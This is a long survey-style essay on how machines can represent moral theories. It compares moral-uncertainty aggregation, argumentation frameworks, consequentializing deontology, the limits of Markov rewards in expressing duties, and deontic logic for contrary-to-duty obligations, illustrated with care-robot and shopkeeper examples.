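Kolker and colleagues define non-acceptability in words as the probability of reaching an outcome that a theory condemns, added up over the theories. They call this equivalent to the formula

N(π) = Σ P(h) × |X(h)|

where P(h) is the probability of outcome h under plan π, and X(h) is the set of attacks on it. But each attack in X(h) pairs a theory with an attacking argument, so the formula counts a theory again for every argument it supports.

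In the two-hour case, waiting can end in three ways: Hal dies in the first hour, dies in the second, or survives both. Each outcome attacks the theft on the same ground, that Hal could have avoided stealing. The ban adds 1 to the score for stealing under the definition in words, but 3 under the formula. If the two hours were divided into ten-minute steps, waiting could end in 13 ways and the ban would add 13 under the formula, although nothing morally important would have changed.

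The published scores follow the definition in words, since the ban adds 0.128 only once. This is the better method, but its results depend on how the designer divides up the *theories*. If someone entered the ban on theft twice, once as a law and once as a property right, its weight would double. Seven copies would raise the score for stealing to 0.109 + 7 × 0.128 ≈ 1.005, so Hal would wait instead of stealing.

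### The house that would not evacuate

Other designers apply each theory separately to a shared description of the situation to get a verdict from each. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, works this way. The designer describes the actions and their effects as a causal network and assigns utilities to the facts. Each ethical principle is a set of logical formulas, which the program checks against the network.

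*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) lists act utilitarianism among HERA's principles, and a rule that compares actions by their worst consequences. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a test for whether an action treats someone merely as a means. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the concern that a person has to build the causal network beforehand and the machine cannot revise it when circumstances change.

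Even a simple network can give a surprising verdict. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home programmed with HERA's version of the doctrine of double effect. During a fire at night, the house can switch on the lights and tell people to leave. The designers assigned a utility of −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and +10 to people's safety.

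HERA counts one fact as a cause of another if removing the first would also remove the second. Without the lights, people cannot see, so they cannot leave and are not safe. The lights are therefore a bad effect that serves as the means to a good one. The doctrine of double effect forbids this, so the house may not evacuate anybody. As printed, the example also breaks the doctrine's rule against intending a bad effect, because the house intends the lights to be on.

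The −1 is a sensible value in a utilitarian calculation, where the total is still +9, but under double effect it ruled out the action, as any negative number would have, however small. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights rather than the means of escape. They also conclude that stakeholders' approval of a program's values is not enough, because people could approve every number in this example without noticing the result. They recommend also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates in a fire.

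### Eight principles and three treatments

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides ethical reasoning into four models. The first tracks events, the second traces what caused what, the third defines which effects are good, and the fourth determines which acts are right. A designer can replace one model and keep the others, and so see how much a verdict depends on each.

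Their example is a doctor with three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the patients it kills. When the good consists in being helpful, which here means curing and not killing, the program returns these verdicts:

| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
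| Do nothing purely harmful | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Benefits must outweigh costs | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Rule utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Code of conduct against killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
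| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Berreby and colleagues kept the act-utilitarian rule for deciding what is right but changed the definition of the good from helpfulness to respect for the right to life. This changed the act-utilitarian choice from Gamma to Alpha. Under their theory of rights, any event that involves people without violating a right counts as good, so even patients whose condition does not change add to the total. Alpha scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40.

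The Kantian row is less convincing. The program forbids any act that causes an event that involves people and is not the act's aim. A treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would fail, although the doctor had not used that patient as a means to anything. The rule also does not detect the distinctive feature of Gamma, which is that some patients' deaths provide organs for others. The program's double effect rule does detect this, because it checks whether a bad event leads to a good one.

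Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, object that the framework applies one principle at a time to each act and leaves the agent without a final decision when the principles conflict. Counting the verdicts would not help much here, because Beta and Gamma each have four in favour and four against, and the result would depend on the decision to include five consequentialist principles and three deontological ones. Separate verdicts are more informative than a total for a doctor who wants to see the disagreement, but a machine that has to act alone also needs a way to reach a final decision.

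### Letting theories vote

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives each theory a *credence*, which is how strongly the designer or the stakeholders believe in it. The simplest way to combine theories is to multiply each theory's value for an action by its credence and add the results. In the library case, suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and the duty to protect data has 0.4. Recommending the book scores 0.6 × 0.54 − 0.4P, where P is the penalty for a breach, and ignoring it scores 0.6 × 0.30. The library recommends the book if P is less than 0.36. But neither theory determines whether P should be 0.1 or 100 on a scale where passing a test is worth 1.

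Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for a method in which a theory's influence depends on its credence rather than the size of its numbers. In *Nash voting*, every theory gets the same total number of votes to use over a series of decisions, and the program scales the votes by credence. Each theory is represented by a separate program that learns to use the theory's votes as effectively as possible.

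This encourages tactical voting. A program may put everything on its favourite option even if it barely prefers it to the next, so a compromise that suits everyone fairly well can never win. Raising the stakes for one theory also fails to give it more influence. *Variance voting* removes the tactics by calculating the votes directly:

vote(a) = Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(a) is the expected value the theory assigns to action a, μᵢ is its average value across the available actions, and σᵢ is the spread of those values. Dividing by σᵢ puts the theories on a similar scale.

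If we apply this to the library's decision alone, each theory gives +1 to the option it favours and −1 to the other, so recommending wins with 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Now suppose the library could also close for the night, which breaches nobody's privacy but has a utility of −10. This option greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian values, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.30 now has little effect on the votes. The votes become −0.13 for recommending, 0.69 for ignoring and −0.57 for closing, so adding an option that nobody would choose has reversed the decision between the other two.

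Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over all the situations the machine may encounter, which should reduce the effect of one strange option. But some flaw of this type is unavoidable. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that any non-random voting system has at least one of three defects: it lets a single voter dictate the result, it sometimes chooses an option when everyone prefers another, or it lets irrelevant options affect the outcome. In their experiments, Nash voting resisted irrelevant options better than variance voting did, but it often failed to settle into a stable result.

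Credences solve the problem of duplicate theories because they must add up to 1. A designer who enters the ban on theft twice has to divide its credence between the copies. Kolker and colleagues' ranks don't have to add up to a fixed total.

### Can the values of different theories be compared?

Some moral theories have enough in common to be compared. A human headache could be equally bad under a utilitarian theory that counts only humans and one that also counts animals, so a designer could use it as a common unit. Utilitarianism and a duty to protect personal data share no such unit, and Ecoffet and Lehman think the judgements of utilitarian and deontological theories may be fundamentally incomparable.

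Ecoffet and Lehman take their approach from the philosopher William MacAskill, who asks whether theories' preferences can be expressed in comparable units and whether a theory scores its options or only ranks them. Like MacAskill, Ecoffet and Lehman first merge all the comparable theories into one, weighting each by its credence, and then hold a vote between the merged theory and the rest.

The vote still produces an exchange rate, because dividing by the spread determines how much expected utility the library would give up to avoid a breach. This division is justified as a way to treat the theories fairly, but it doesn't measure how bad the breach is. A supporter of either theory could accept the procedure as a reasonable compromise and still think the exchange rate is wrong.

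In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) try to avoid weighing principles. In their example, a care robot's patient refuses medication. The designer gives weights only to facts, assigning 7 to the risk of physical harm and 9 to the strength of the patient's refusal. The program then lists the consistent positions. The robot can respect the patient's autonomy and withhold the medicine, or act for the patient's benefit and give it. The program also shows the penalty for accepting both principles despite the conflict.

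This leaves the decision to a person, who can see what each choice would sacrifice. But Baldi and colleagues add that the robot should "slightly" favour withholding the medicine, because 9 is more than 7. They are assuming that a point of refusal matters as much as a point of risk, which is a judgement about how autonomy compares with the patient's welfare.

### How neutral are these designs?

Kolker and colleagues call their 2023 program "theory-neutral". It is neutral about formats, since it can hold numbers, true-or-false values and other types. Like the other designs, though, it requires every theory to accept some substantial assumptions:

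| Design | What happens when theories disagree | What every theory must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Kolker and colleagues | The program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes each theory condemns | Wrongs count in proportion to their probability |
| HERA | People compare the separate verdicts | One causal network and one set of utilities serve all the principles |
| Berreby and colleagues | People compare the separate verdicts | One account of what caused what |
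| Ecoffet and Lehman | The theories vote, weighted by credence | Each theory's preferences fit a numerical scale |

The numerical scale in the last row excludes views that give a duty strict priority over every other value. Ecoffet and Lehman rely on a standard set of axioms for rational preferences, one of which implies that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth taking for some gain. Anyone who gives a duty strict priority denies this.

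Kolker and colleagues judge a plan from the end of each outcome, whereas Hansson also considered how the plan would look along the way. In the 2023 paper, they ask whether an action that makes someone unhappy is still open to criticism if it later compensates that person, and leave the question for future work. A Kantian would have to write the agent's reasons into the description of the situation, because the program evaluates transitions and has no separate place for a maxim.

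The planner in the 2025 paper also relies on moral worth being *additive*, meaning that a better beginning followed by a better continuation must be better overall. The program uses this property to build plans backwards from their final steps. Expected utility satisfies this condition easily, but equal treatment may not. If a robot has one free hour in the morning and another in the afternoon, a duty to treat Hal and Carla equally favours visiting Carla in the afternoon only if Hal had the morning visit. The planner would therefore need a record of the morning to choose correctly. Kolker and colleagues note that a theory could pass all such information through the calculation, but the amount would grow exponentially.

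Perhaps the hardest assumption for a deontologist to accept is that an action is open to criticism only if an alternative would have been better. Hansson defends this by arguing that choosing one action always means choosing it instead of another. The assumption also ensures that the program always has an answer, which a filter cannot guarantee. But if every option involves a theft, the ban on stealing counts against none of them, and the program reports a non-acceptability of 0. Someone who believes that stealing wrongs the owner even when it is unavoidable would expect the theft to appear in the result.

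Kolker and colleagues have so far tested the design only with theories based on maximising expected utility and with bans on particular acts. They name virtue ethics as one of the theories still to try.

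## Which deontological verdicts a ranking or reward can reproduce

A designer could care only about verdicts, even though deontologists may object to judging an act only against its alternatives. If maximising some ranking or reward always selects acts that a deontological theory permits, the program will behave correctly even if its numbers don't capture everything the duty means. Such a ranking exists for many duties, but philosophers and computer scientists have proved that none can exist for others.

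### Putting the duty into the outcome

*Consequentializing* a moral theory means ranking outcomes so that choosing the best available one yields the same verdicts as the theory. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes a recipe that James Dreier published in 1993. Dreier takes the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant and adds them to the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence gets lexical priority over everything else. Dreier and Douglas Portmore, among others, have claimed that this works for every moral theory, or something close to it.

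Suppose two strangers will each kill someone unless Ann kills one innocent person. Many deontologists think Ann must not do it. A ranking based on the total number of killings gives the opposite verdict, because one killing is better than two. The obvious fix is to make Ann's ranking count only killings by Ann.

This repair is not always enough. Suppose Ann knows that she will give in to a gang's threats and kill two people tomorrow, unless she kills one person for the gang today. A deontologist can hold that she may not kill today even to prevent killings of her own. Her ranking therefore has to depend on the time as well as the agent:

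| What the ranking counts | Strangers will kill two | Ann will kill two tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| All killings | Kill (1 against 2) | Kill (1 against 2) |
| Killings by Ann | Refuse (0 against 1) | Kill (1 against 2) |
| Killings by Ann today | Refuse (0 against 1) | Refuse (0 against 1) |

Tomorrow's ranking will count tomorrow's killings, so resisting the gang will rank higher then too. A program can store all these rankings as one rule with two variables, the agent and the time.

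Brown doubts that a theory with a separate ranking for each person is still consequentialist, since there is no longer one good that everybody ought to maximise. He also considers a single ranking of pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a person, so that a world where Ann kills can rank low for Ann without ranking low for Bob. But nobody has to choose between a world as it is for Ann and a world as it is for Bob. Many rankings of the pairs therefore fit everyone's duties equally well, and nothing makes one of them *the* good.

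Other philosophers think the two kinds of theory differ less. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) argues that some versions of deontology do not require agents to be specially concerned with their own acts. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues against Brown that a consequentialist can accept constraints like Ann's while holding that outcomes have the same value for everyone. A programmer does not need to settle this dispute, because every ranking that fits the duties gives Ann the same verdicts.

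### Theories that no single ranking fits

Brown proves that one ranking of outcomes, shared by all agents, can reproduce a theory's verdicts if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: which options are right does not depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one right option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

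Giving each agent a separate ranking removes the need for agent neutrality, but each ranking still has to meet the other two conditions. A complete ranking of a finite list puts at least one option at the top, and an option at the top is right. If x is at the top of a list and y is not, then x ranks above y, so y cannot be at the top of any list that includes x.

The converse takes more work. Brown builds the ranking from pairs, placing y at least as high as x if the theory permits y when x is the only alternative. The danger is an inconsistency in which y is at least as high as x, and z is at least as high as y, but z is lower than x. The proof rules this out:

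1. Since z is lower than x, z is wrong when x is the only alternative. By dominance, z is also wrong in a choice among all three.
2. If y were right among all three, y would dominate z, and z would be wrong when y is the only alternative. But z is right in that choice, so y must be wrong among all three.
3. By the same reasoning, x is wrong among all three, since otherwise x would dominate y.
4. All three options are now wrong. This is a dilemma, which the theory does not allow, so the inconsistency cannot arise.

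A theory with absolute duties can easily fail the condition about dilemmas. The care robot that must neither take Carla's insulin nor leave Hal untreated had no right option, so the filter returned an empty list. No ranking can rule out every option in this way. Brown thinks that leaving some options unranked against each other would not help. If no option is better than taking the insulin, then taking it is one of the best options, and a consequentialist must permit it.

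Theories that ask for less than the best can fail the dominance condition. Brown's example permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the well-being of every alternative:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the options | 100, 80, 120 | 100, 80, 60 |
| Minimum for a right option | 96 | 80 |
| Right options | 100 and 120 | 100 and 80 |

The first choice requires a ranking to put 100 above 80, and the second requires it to put them level.

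A theory that lets people sacrifice their own interests has the same problem. Brown's example, taken from the philosopher Ted Sider, permits an act if it does the most good overall, or the most good for everyone except the agent. Suppose Ann can give 1 point each to herself and Bob, 1 point to Bob alone, or 1 point to herself alone. With all three options available, she may choose either of the first two but not the third. If she can no longer benefit both of them, she may choose either remaining option, since the total is 1 either way. Many people would agree that the chance to benefit both makes a difference.

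When Ecoffet and Lehman's theories voted on the library's decision, an extra option could reverse the choice between two others, which was a defect. In Sider's theory, however, the extra option is morally relevant. A program like MedEthEx, which compares two options at a time, could not represent this theory unless its scores recorded which other options were available.

### A ranking with a cut-off

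A ranking can express dilemmas if the program does not have to choose the top option. Hansson, who devised hypothetical retrospection, has also based a logic of norms on preferences, starting from the principle that anything worse than something wrong is itself wrong. A designer could apply this by ranking the options and forbidding everything below a cutoff. If both of the care robot's options fall below the cutoff, both are wrong.

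Hansson's principle also shows why Ann's ranking cannot count every killing. If it did, letting the strangers kill two people would be worse than killing one. Then if killing one is wrong, refusing is wrong too, and Ann has no right option. A deontologist who thinks she may refuse needs the ranking that counts only her own killings today.

A fixed line cannot reproduce Brown's 80 per cent rule, because the option worth 80 would have to be below the line in one choice and on or above it in the other. The designer would have to move the line depending on the other options available.

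### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe a more flexible format. It represents a moral theory in two parts: a list of the properties that matter in each situation, and a relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in situation K, then x is right when

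N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available option y

where ⊵ means "outweighs or equals". A property can depend on the option, the situation or both.

Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show why a ranking of the options is not always enough. A polite guest does not take the biggest piece of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the large piece is gone, the medium piece is the biggest, so the guest may take only the small one. A ranking would have to put the medium and small pieces level and also put the small piece higher. Dietrich and List's format needs only one relevant property, that of being the biggest piece available. Having no relevant property outweighs having this one, and the medium piece has it only in the second situation.

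A ranking can match any set of verdicts if each option's description includes the whole situation. "The medium piece when there is a bigger one" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" would then be different options. Dietrich and List object that no option would ever appear in two choices. The ranking would only list the verdicts one by one, so a program using it could look up past answers but would have nothing to apply to a new case.

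Their own format can become trivial in the same way, because someone could count "being option x in situation K" as a relevant property. They acknowledge that they need to exclude such properties. The two formats are therefore closer than they first appear. Each is informative only if its descriptions apply to more than one choice, and somebody must decide which descriptions to allow.

The format's clearer advantage is that it separates things that a single ranking merges. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine of them if a visitor called Jim kills the other one. A theory that minimises deaths has one kind of relevant property, the number of deaths, and requires Jim to accept. Dietrich and List's deontological theory adds the property "the option involves an act of killing by the chooser".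 No set of properties that includes this one outweighs or equals any other, so Jim must decline. The same rule forbids the captain to kill the ten, without a separate ranking for the captain. If all of Jim's options involved killing, all of them would be wrong.

Two theories can also treat the same properties as relevant but weigh them differently. One of Dietrich and List's theories minimises violations of rights, and another forbids them all. In the first, a smaller set of violations outweighs a larger one, whereas in the second only an empty set outweighs any other. Dietrich and List describe the first as Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights", but their relevant properties cover only rights that the *agent* would violate, whereas Nozick's theory also counts violations by other people. As Dietrich and List define them, both theories forbid Ann to kill, and they disagree only when every option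 violates a right.

Two theories can also give the same verdicts but differ in what they treat as relevant. One version of egoism gives each person a different list, with Ann's welfare on Ann's list and Bob's on Bob's. Another gives everyone the same one-item list, "the agent's own welfare". A designer would store the first as a separate file for each person and the second as a single file for everyone. Only the second would cover a new user without another file.

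### Rewards for a series of decisions

A reward has to do more than a ranking of single acts, because a machine collects rewards over many steps. In reinforcement learning, the machine looks for the policy (the choice of an action for every state) with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for a little less. The standard kind of reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends on the current state and action but not on how the machine got there.

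Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a designer who knows which policies are acceptable cannot always find a reward that favours exactly those policies. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state.

If we swap the names of the actions in one of the states, this becomes a duty of equal treatment. Suppose a robot shopkeeper serves Hal and Carla in turn, charging each of them either the full price or a discounted one. It may charge both the full price or give both the discount, but may not treat them differently. Let h₁ and h₂ be the total rewards from serving Hal at the full and discounted prices, and let c₁ and c₂ be the same for Carla:

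| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Full price for both | h₁ + c₁ | Yes |
| Discount for both | h₂ + c₂ | Yes |
| Discount for Carla only | h₁ + c₂ | No |
| Discount for Hal only | h₂ + c₁ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to h₁ + h₂ + c₁ + c₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the sum of the acceptable totals would be larger. Therefore, no reward of this kind can express the duty.

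The designer could still build a fair robot by giving it a point for each customer who pays the full price. Charging both the full price then scores 2, treating them differently scores 1, and giving both the discount scores 0. The robot will choose the first policy, which is fair. But a checker using the same scores would rate giving both the discount, which is also fair, below treating them differently, which is unfair.

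The distinction between choosing well and judging well also applies to a duty to help at least one of two people, Hal and Carla. If each person helped earns one point, every acceptable policy scores at least 1 and helping nobody scores 0. These scores separate right from wrong, but a machine that maximises the score will always help both, as if the duty required it. Giving the three acceptable policies equal scores does not solve this. If helping both scores the same as helping only Hal, then helping Carla adds nothing. By the same argument, helping Hal adds nothing, so helping nobody would also score the same.

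Abel and colleagues describe another kind of failure, in which two policies differ only in what they do in a state the machine never reaches. If nobody ever asks about Hal's health, a robot that would have lied about it gets the same reward as an honest robot.

They also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single state, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They tested it on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward could express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real duties are not random sets of policies, so the experiment doesn't measure how many duties a reward can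 express. A designer with a small model could, however, run the algorithm on a particular duty.

Using several rewards solves much of the problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, several rewards together can characterise any set of policies that do not involve chance. For the shopkeeper, two rewards are enough. One adds a point for charging Hal the full price and subtracts one for charging Carla the full price, and the other does the reverse. If the visits to each customer count equally, both fair policies score 0 on both rewards, while each unfair policy scores −1 on one of them. The robot can then reject any policy with a negative score.

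### Strict priority, diminishing benefits and open doors

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study more general types of task. They require a reward to put *all* policies in the right order, because in complex environments a learning program rarely finds the best policy and has to choose well among the rest. They also show that if a reward only has to rank one chosen policy best, such a reward always exists, as long as the policy does not involve chance or depend on the past.

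Their first theorem shows that a single reward can reproduce the ordering given by a combination of several rewards only if that combination is a weighted sum. This excludes lexical priority, except in trivial cases, and maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

A weighted sum cannot reproduce lexical priority across all probabilities. Suppose a robot puts life before comfort and has two equally safe plans, one of which scores 1 point more for comfort. If that plan also carried a one in a million chance of an act that loses 1 point for life, lexical priority would rank it below the other. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if life has more than a million times the weight of comfort, and if the chance were one in a billion, life would need more than a billion times the weight. No finite weight works for every probability, and giving comfort a weight of zero would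 tie the two original plans, which lexical priority ranks by comfort. Some designers may welcome this limitation, since strict priority also stopped the robot from making Hal a cup of tea.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach keep duties strict by capping the total value of small benefits. For example, the first cured headache might be worth 2.5 points, the second 1.25 and the third 0.625, so that the total never reaches 5. A Markov reward cannot do this, because it gives the same amount for the same act in the same state, however many headaches the machine has already cured. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward can rescale another reward's totals or shift them by a constant, but cannot make them level off like this without changing their order. The proof assumes that each step's reward counts for at least half as much as the one before, which is nearly always true in practice.

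They also discuss what they call *modal* tasks, which concern what remains possible. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Duties that protect people's freedom often have this form. A care robot that locks Hal in a room restricts his freedom even if he is happy there and never tries the door.

In any one environment, a designer can express such a task by working out which states leave no way back and penalising them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does this in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. Suppose Hal is in the kitchen and the robot has locked the door to the hall. This state needs a penalty in a house with no other way out, but not in one where he can leave through the garden. Skalse and Abate think listing the states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant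 to work in environments the designer does not know in detail. But the list might be manageable for a robot that will work in only one house.

### What memory can repair

A designer can get round some of these results by adding facts about the past to the state, so that a reward based on the current state can take history into account. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple way of constructing states has already resolved a counterexample of the kind Abel and colleagues describe. How far this helps depends on the task:

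| Task | Does memory help? | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Charge Hal and Carla the same price | Yes | The last price charged |
| Help at least one person | Yes | Whether it has helped anyone this round |
| Cap the value of small benefits | Yes | The number of benefits so far |
| Put life strictly before comfort | No | Two separate scores |
| Be ready to tell the truth if asked | No | A test in which somebody asks |
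| Never trap anybody | Not across different houses | A map of the exits |
| Treat every option as wrong | No | A cut-off that all the options can fail |

The shopkeeper's reward could subtract a point whenever the robot charges a different price from last time. Both fair policies would then score 0, and both unfair ones would lose points at every visit after the first. Adding a record of the past does not help with strict priority, because Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to any finite set of states, including states that contain such a record. Skalse and Abate point out that specialised algorithms can learn tasks with strict priorities by keeping the rewards separate.

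Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible records. Ten facts give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. A machine that learns by trial and error would visit almost none of them, and Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for focusing on rewards that ignore history. Skalse and Abate mention a more compact alternative, the *reward machine*, an automaton that tracks only the events that affect the reward.

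Someone has to decide which past events the system records. A shopkeeper robot that stores only its last price will treat Carla like the previous customer, even if it overcharged her all winter and owes her a refund.

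## What the values leave out of an obligation

For many duties, a ranking or a reward is enough for a checker to return the right verdict on every act. A critic could still object that the program captures the verdicts but not the obligation. One way to test this objection is to look for two cases that receive the same stored value even though the people in them have different obligations. If such a pair exists, we can ask whether a richer format would distinguish the two cases.

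### Duties that follow a breach

Hal has taken Carla's insulin while she was out. He ought to leave her a note so that she can get more before her next dose. If he had not taken the insulin, leaving the note would have been wrong, because it would have sent her to the pharmacy for nothing. The duty to leave the note is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that applies because someone has broken another duty.

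A program that stores one flag for each act cannot represent the rule that Hal should leave a note if he takes the insulin but not otherwise. Marking the note "required" is wrong if he leaves the insulin alone, and marking it "forbidden" is wrong if he takes it. Flags for combinations of acts fail too. Taking the insulin is a breach with or without a note, so both combinations are marked "forbidden". Hal has already taken the insulin, and he cannot learn from these identical flags that keeping quiet would make things worse.

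The philosopher Roderick Chisholm used a case with this structure to reveal a problem in *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. In the standard version, □p means that p ought to be the case. It is true if p holds in every ideal world, a possible world where everything is as it ought to be, and the logic assumes that there is at least one such world. For Hal, the puzzle consists of four statements:

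- Hal ought not to take the insulin.
- He takes it.
- If he takes it, he ought to leave a note.
- If he does not take it, he ought not to leave a note.

These are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A good translation into logic should preserve both features. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, compare three translations of a similar puzzle about theft and punishment. If t means "Hal takes the insulin" and n means "Hal leaves a note", all three contain □¬t and t. They differ in whether □ covers a whole conditional (wide) or only its second half (narrow):

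| Statement | Mixed | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| If he takes it, he ought to leave a note | t → □n | □(t → n) | t → □n |
| If he does not take it, he ought not to leave a note | □(¬t → ¬n) | □(¬t → ¬n) | ¬t → □¬n |

The mixed translation is contradictory:

1. Hal takes the insulin, so he ought to leave a note. There is therefore a note in every ideal world.
2. In every ideal world, Hal leaves the insulin alone, and if he leaves it alone there is no note. There is therefore no note in any ideal world.
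3. At least one ideal world exists, and it would have to both contain a note and not contain one.

The wide translation is consistent, but one of its statements is redundant. In this logic, "if Hal takes the insulin, he leaves a note" counts as true whenever he doesn't take the insulin, and he doesn't take it in any ideal world. The duty to leave a note if he takes the insulin therefore follows from the duty not to take it. The same reasoning also produces a duty to burn down Carla's house if he takes the insulin.

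Furbach and colleagues prefer the narrow translation, which is also consistent and lets a program infer □n once Hal has taken the insulin. But the statement about *not* taking it now follows just from the fact that he takes it, and so would the opposite statement. The translation also implies that in every ideal world Hal leaves the insulin alone but still writes a note about its disappearance.

*Conditional deontic logic* avoids these results by writing O(q | p) for "q ought to be the case, given p". The worlds have a ranking, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p is true. For Hal, the ranking could be:

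1. He leaves the insulin alone and writes no note.
2. He takes it and leaves a note.
3. He takes it and leaves no note, or leaves it alone and writes a false one.

The best worlds overall contain no theft, so Hal ought not to take the insulin. Among the worlds where he takes it, the best contain a note, and among those where he doesn't, the best contain none. The four statements are now consistent. Neither conditional duty follows from the other statements, because a different ranking of the worlds could remove either duty and keep the other.

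A checker can restore contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another duty has been violated, by ranking combinations of acts and choosing the best one still available. It should treat as settled only what the person can no longer change. If Hal is standing at Carla's door, determined to go in and steal, a program that treats the theft as settled will output only that he should leave a note, even though he can still decide not to steal.

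Unlike flags, formulas also let software check a whole set of norms before anyone uses it. Furbach and colleagues used a theorem prover called Hyper to confirm that the mixed translation is inconsistent. They also applied it to an example with two hospital robots, one able to end a patient's life support and the other able to delay pain medication. A code that forbids both acts guarantees the best outcome, but one that forbids only the delay does not.

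### What the agent intends

Hal takes Carla's ladder without asking and returns it the same evening. A stranger takes a ladder from the house next door, intending to sell it. "Has taken property without permission" is true of both as they leave with the ladders. Under English law, only the stranger is a thief, because theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently.

Some programs can store this difference. Singh's maxims include a goal, and HERA records which effects an agent intends. If planning software controls the machine, a designer can also read the intention from the plan by checking whether it includes returning the ladder. A neural network trained with rewards usually has no written plan to inspect.

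*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes inferring an agent's reasons from its behaviour instead. The researchers make the agent give up more to help and measure whether it helps less. They also need to run this test on a morally neutral activity. If the agent does less of the neutral activity but helps as much as before, this is some evidence that it helps for moral reasons. The experiments with trained agents covered only helping, so an agent that kept helping might just have been inflexible, and the researchers draw no conclusion about its morality.

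Even the full comparison can show only how much a duty matters to a machine's choices, not why the machine follows it. A robot with a filter against leaving people unaided would keep helping no matter how much it had to give up, while still weighing such losses in its other activities. It would pass the test perfectly, but only because its designer gave helping priority.

For some duties, the motive may not matter. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) separates duties of right, which the law may enforce, from ethical duties, which require people to act for ethical reasons. A builder who promises to do a job has an ethical duty to keep the promise. If the promise also meets the public criteria for a contract, such as offer and acceptance, the builder has a legal duty as well, and finishing the job only out of fear of a lawsuit fully meets that legal duty.

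Wright concludes that designers should aim for machines that meet duties of right, because programmers can specify these duties without mentioning the agent's intentions. This reason is slightly overstated, since Wright's own list of the elements of murder includes at least reckless awareness. A legal checker would often need information about what a person was knowingly doing, but rarely about the person's deeper motive, which is much harder to establish.

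Wright's approach leaves out many duties to help. Most American states impose no general duty to rescue strangers, and the rest limit it to emergencies where helping is easy and safe. A machine that followed only the duties this approach includes could let a stranger drown, unless it had a specific duty of care, as a care robot might have towards its patient.

### Who holds the claim

Suppose Carla's brother, who is visiting and has no authority over her medicine, gives Hal permission to take her insulin. If the program stores only "somebody in the house gave permission", it treats this case the same as one where Carla agreed. Similarly, a flag for "has paid for the insulin" could be true whether Hal paid Carla or gave the money to a hospital, even though he owes the money to Carla.

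To separate them, a designer can store two names with each duty: the person who has it and the person who holds the corresponding claim. Logicians often write the agent's name as a subscript on the obligation symbol, and a second subscript can identify the claimant. Hal's duty then becomes

O_{Hal, Carla}(¬t)

Wright notes, following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, that duties and claims can be defined in terms of each other. So storing Hal's duty to Carla also stores her claim against him.

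The program can then represent a *waiver*, an act by which the claimant releases the other person from the duty. If Carla says that Hal may take the insulin, the program cancels his duty to her, but permission from her brother leaves the duty in force. Unlike an exception such as "unless a life depends on it", a waiver depends on Carla's decision, and she can change her mind before Hal acts.

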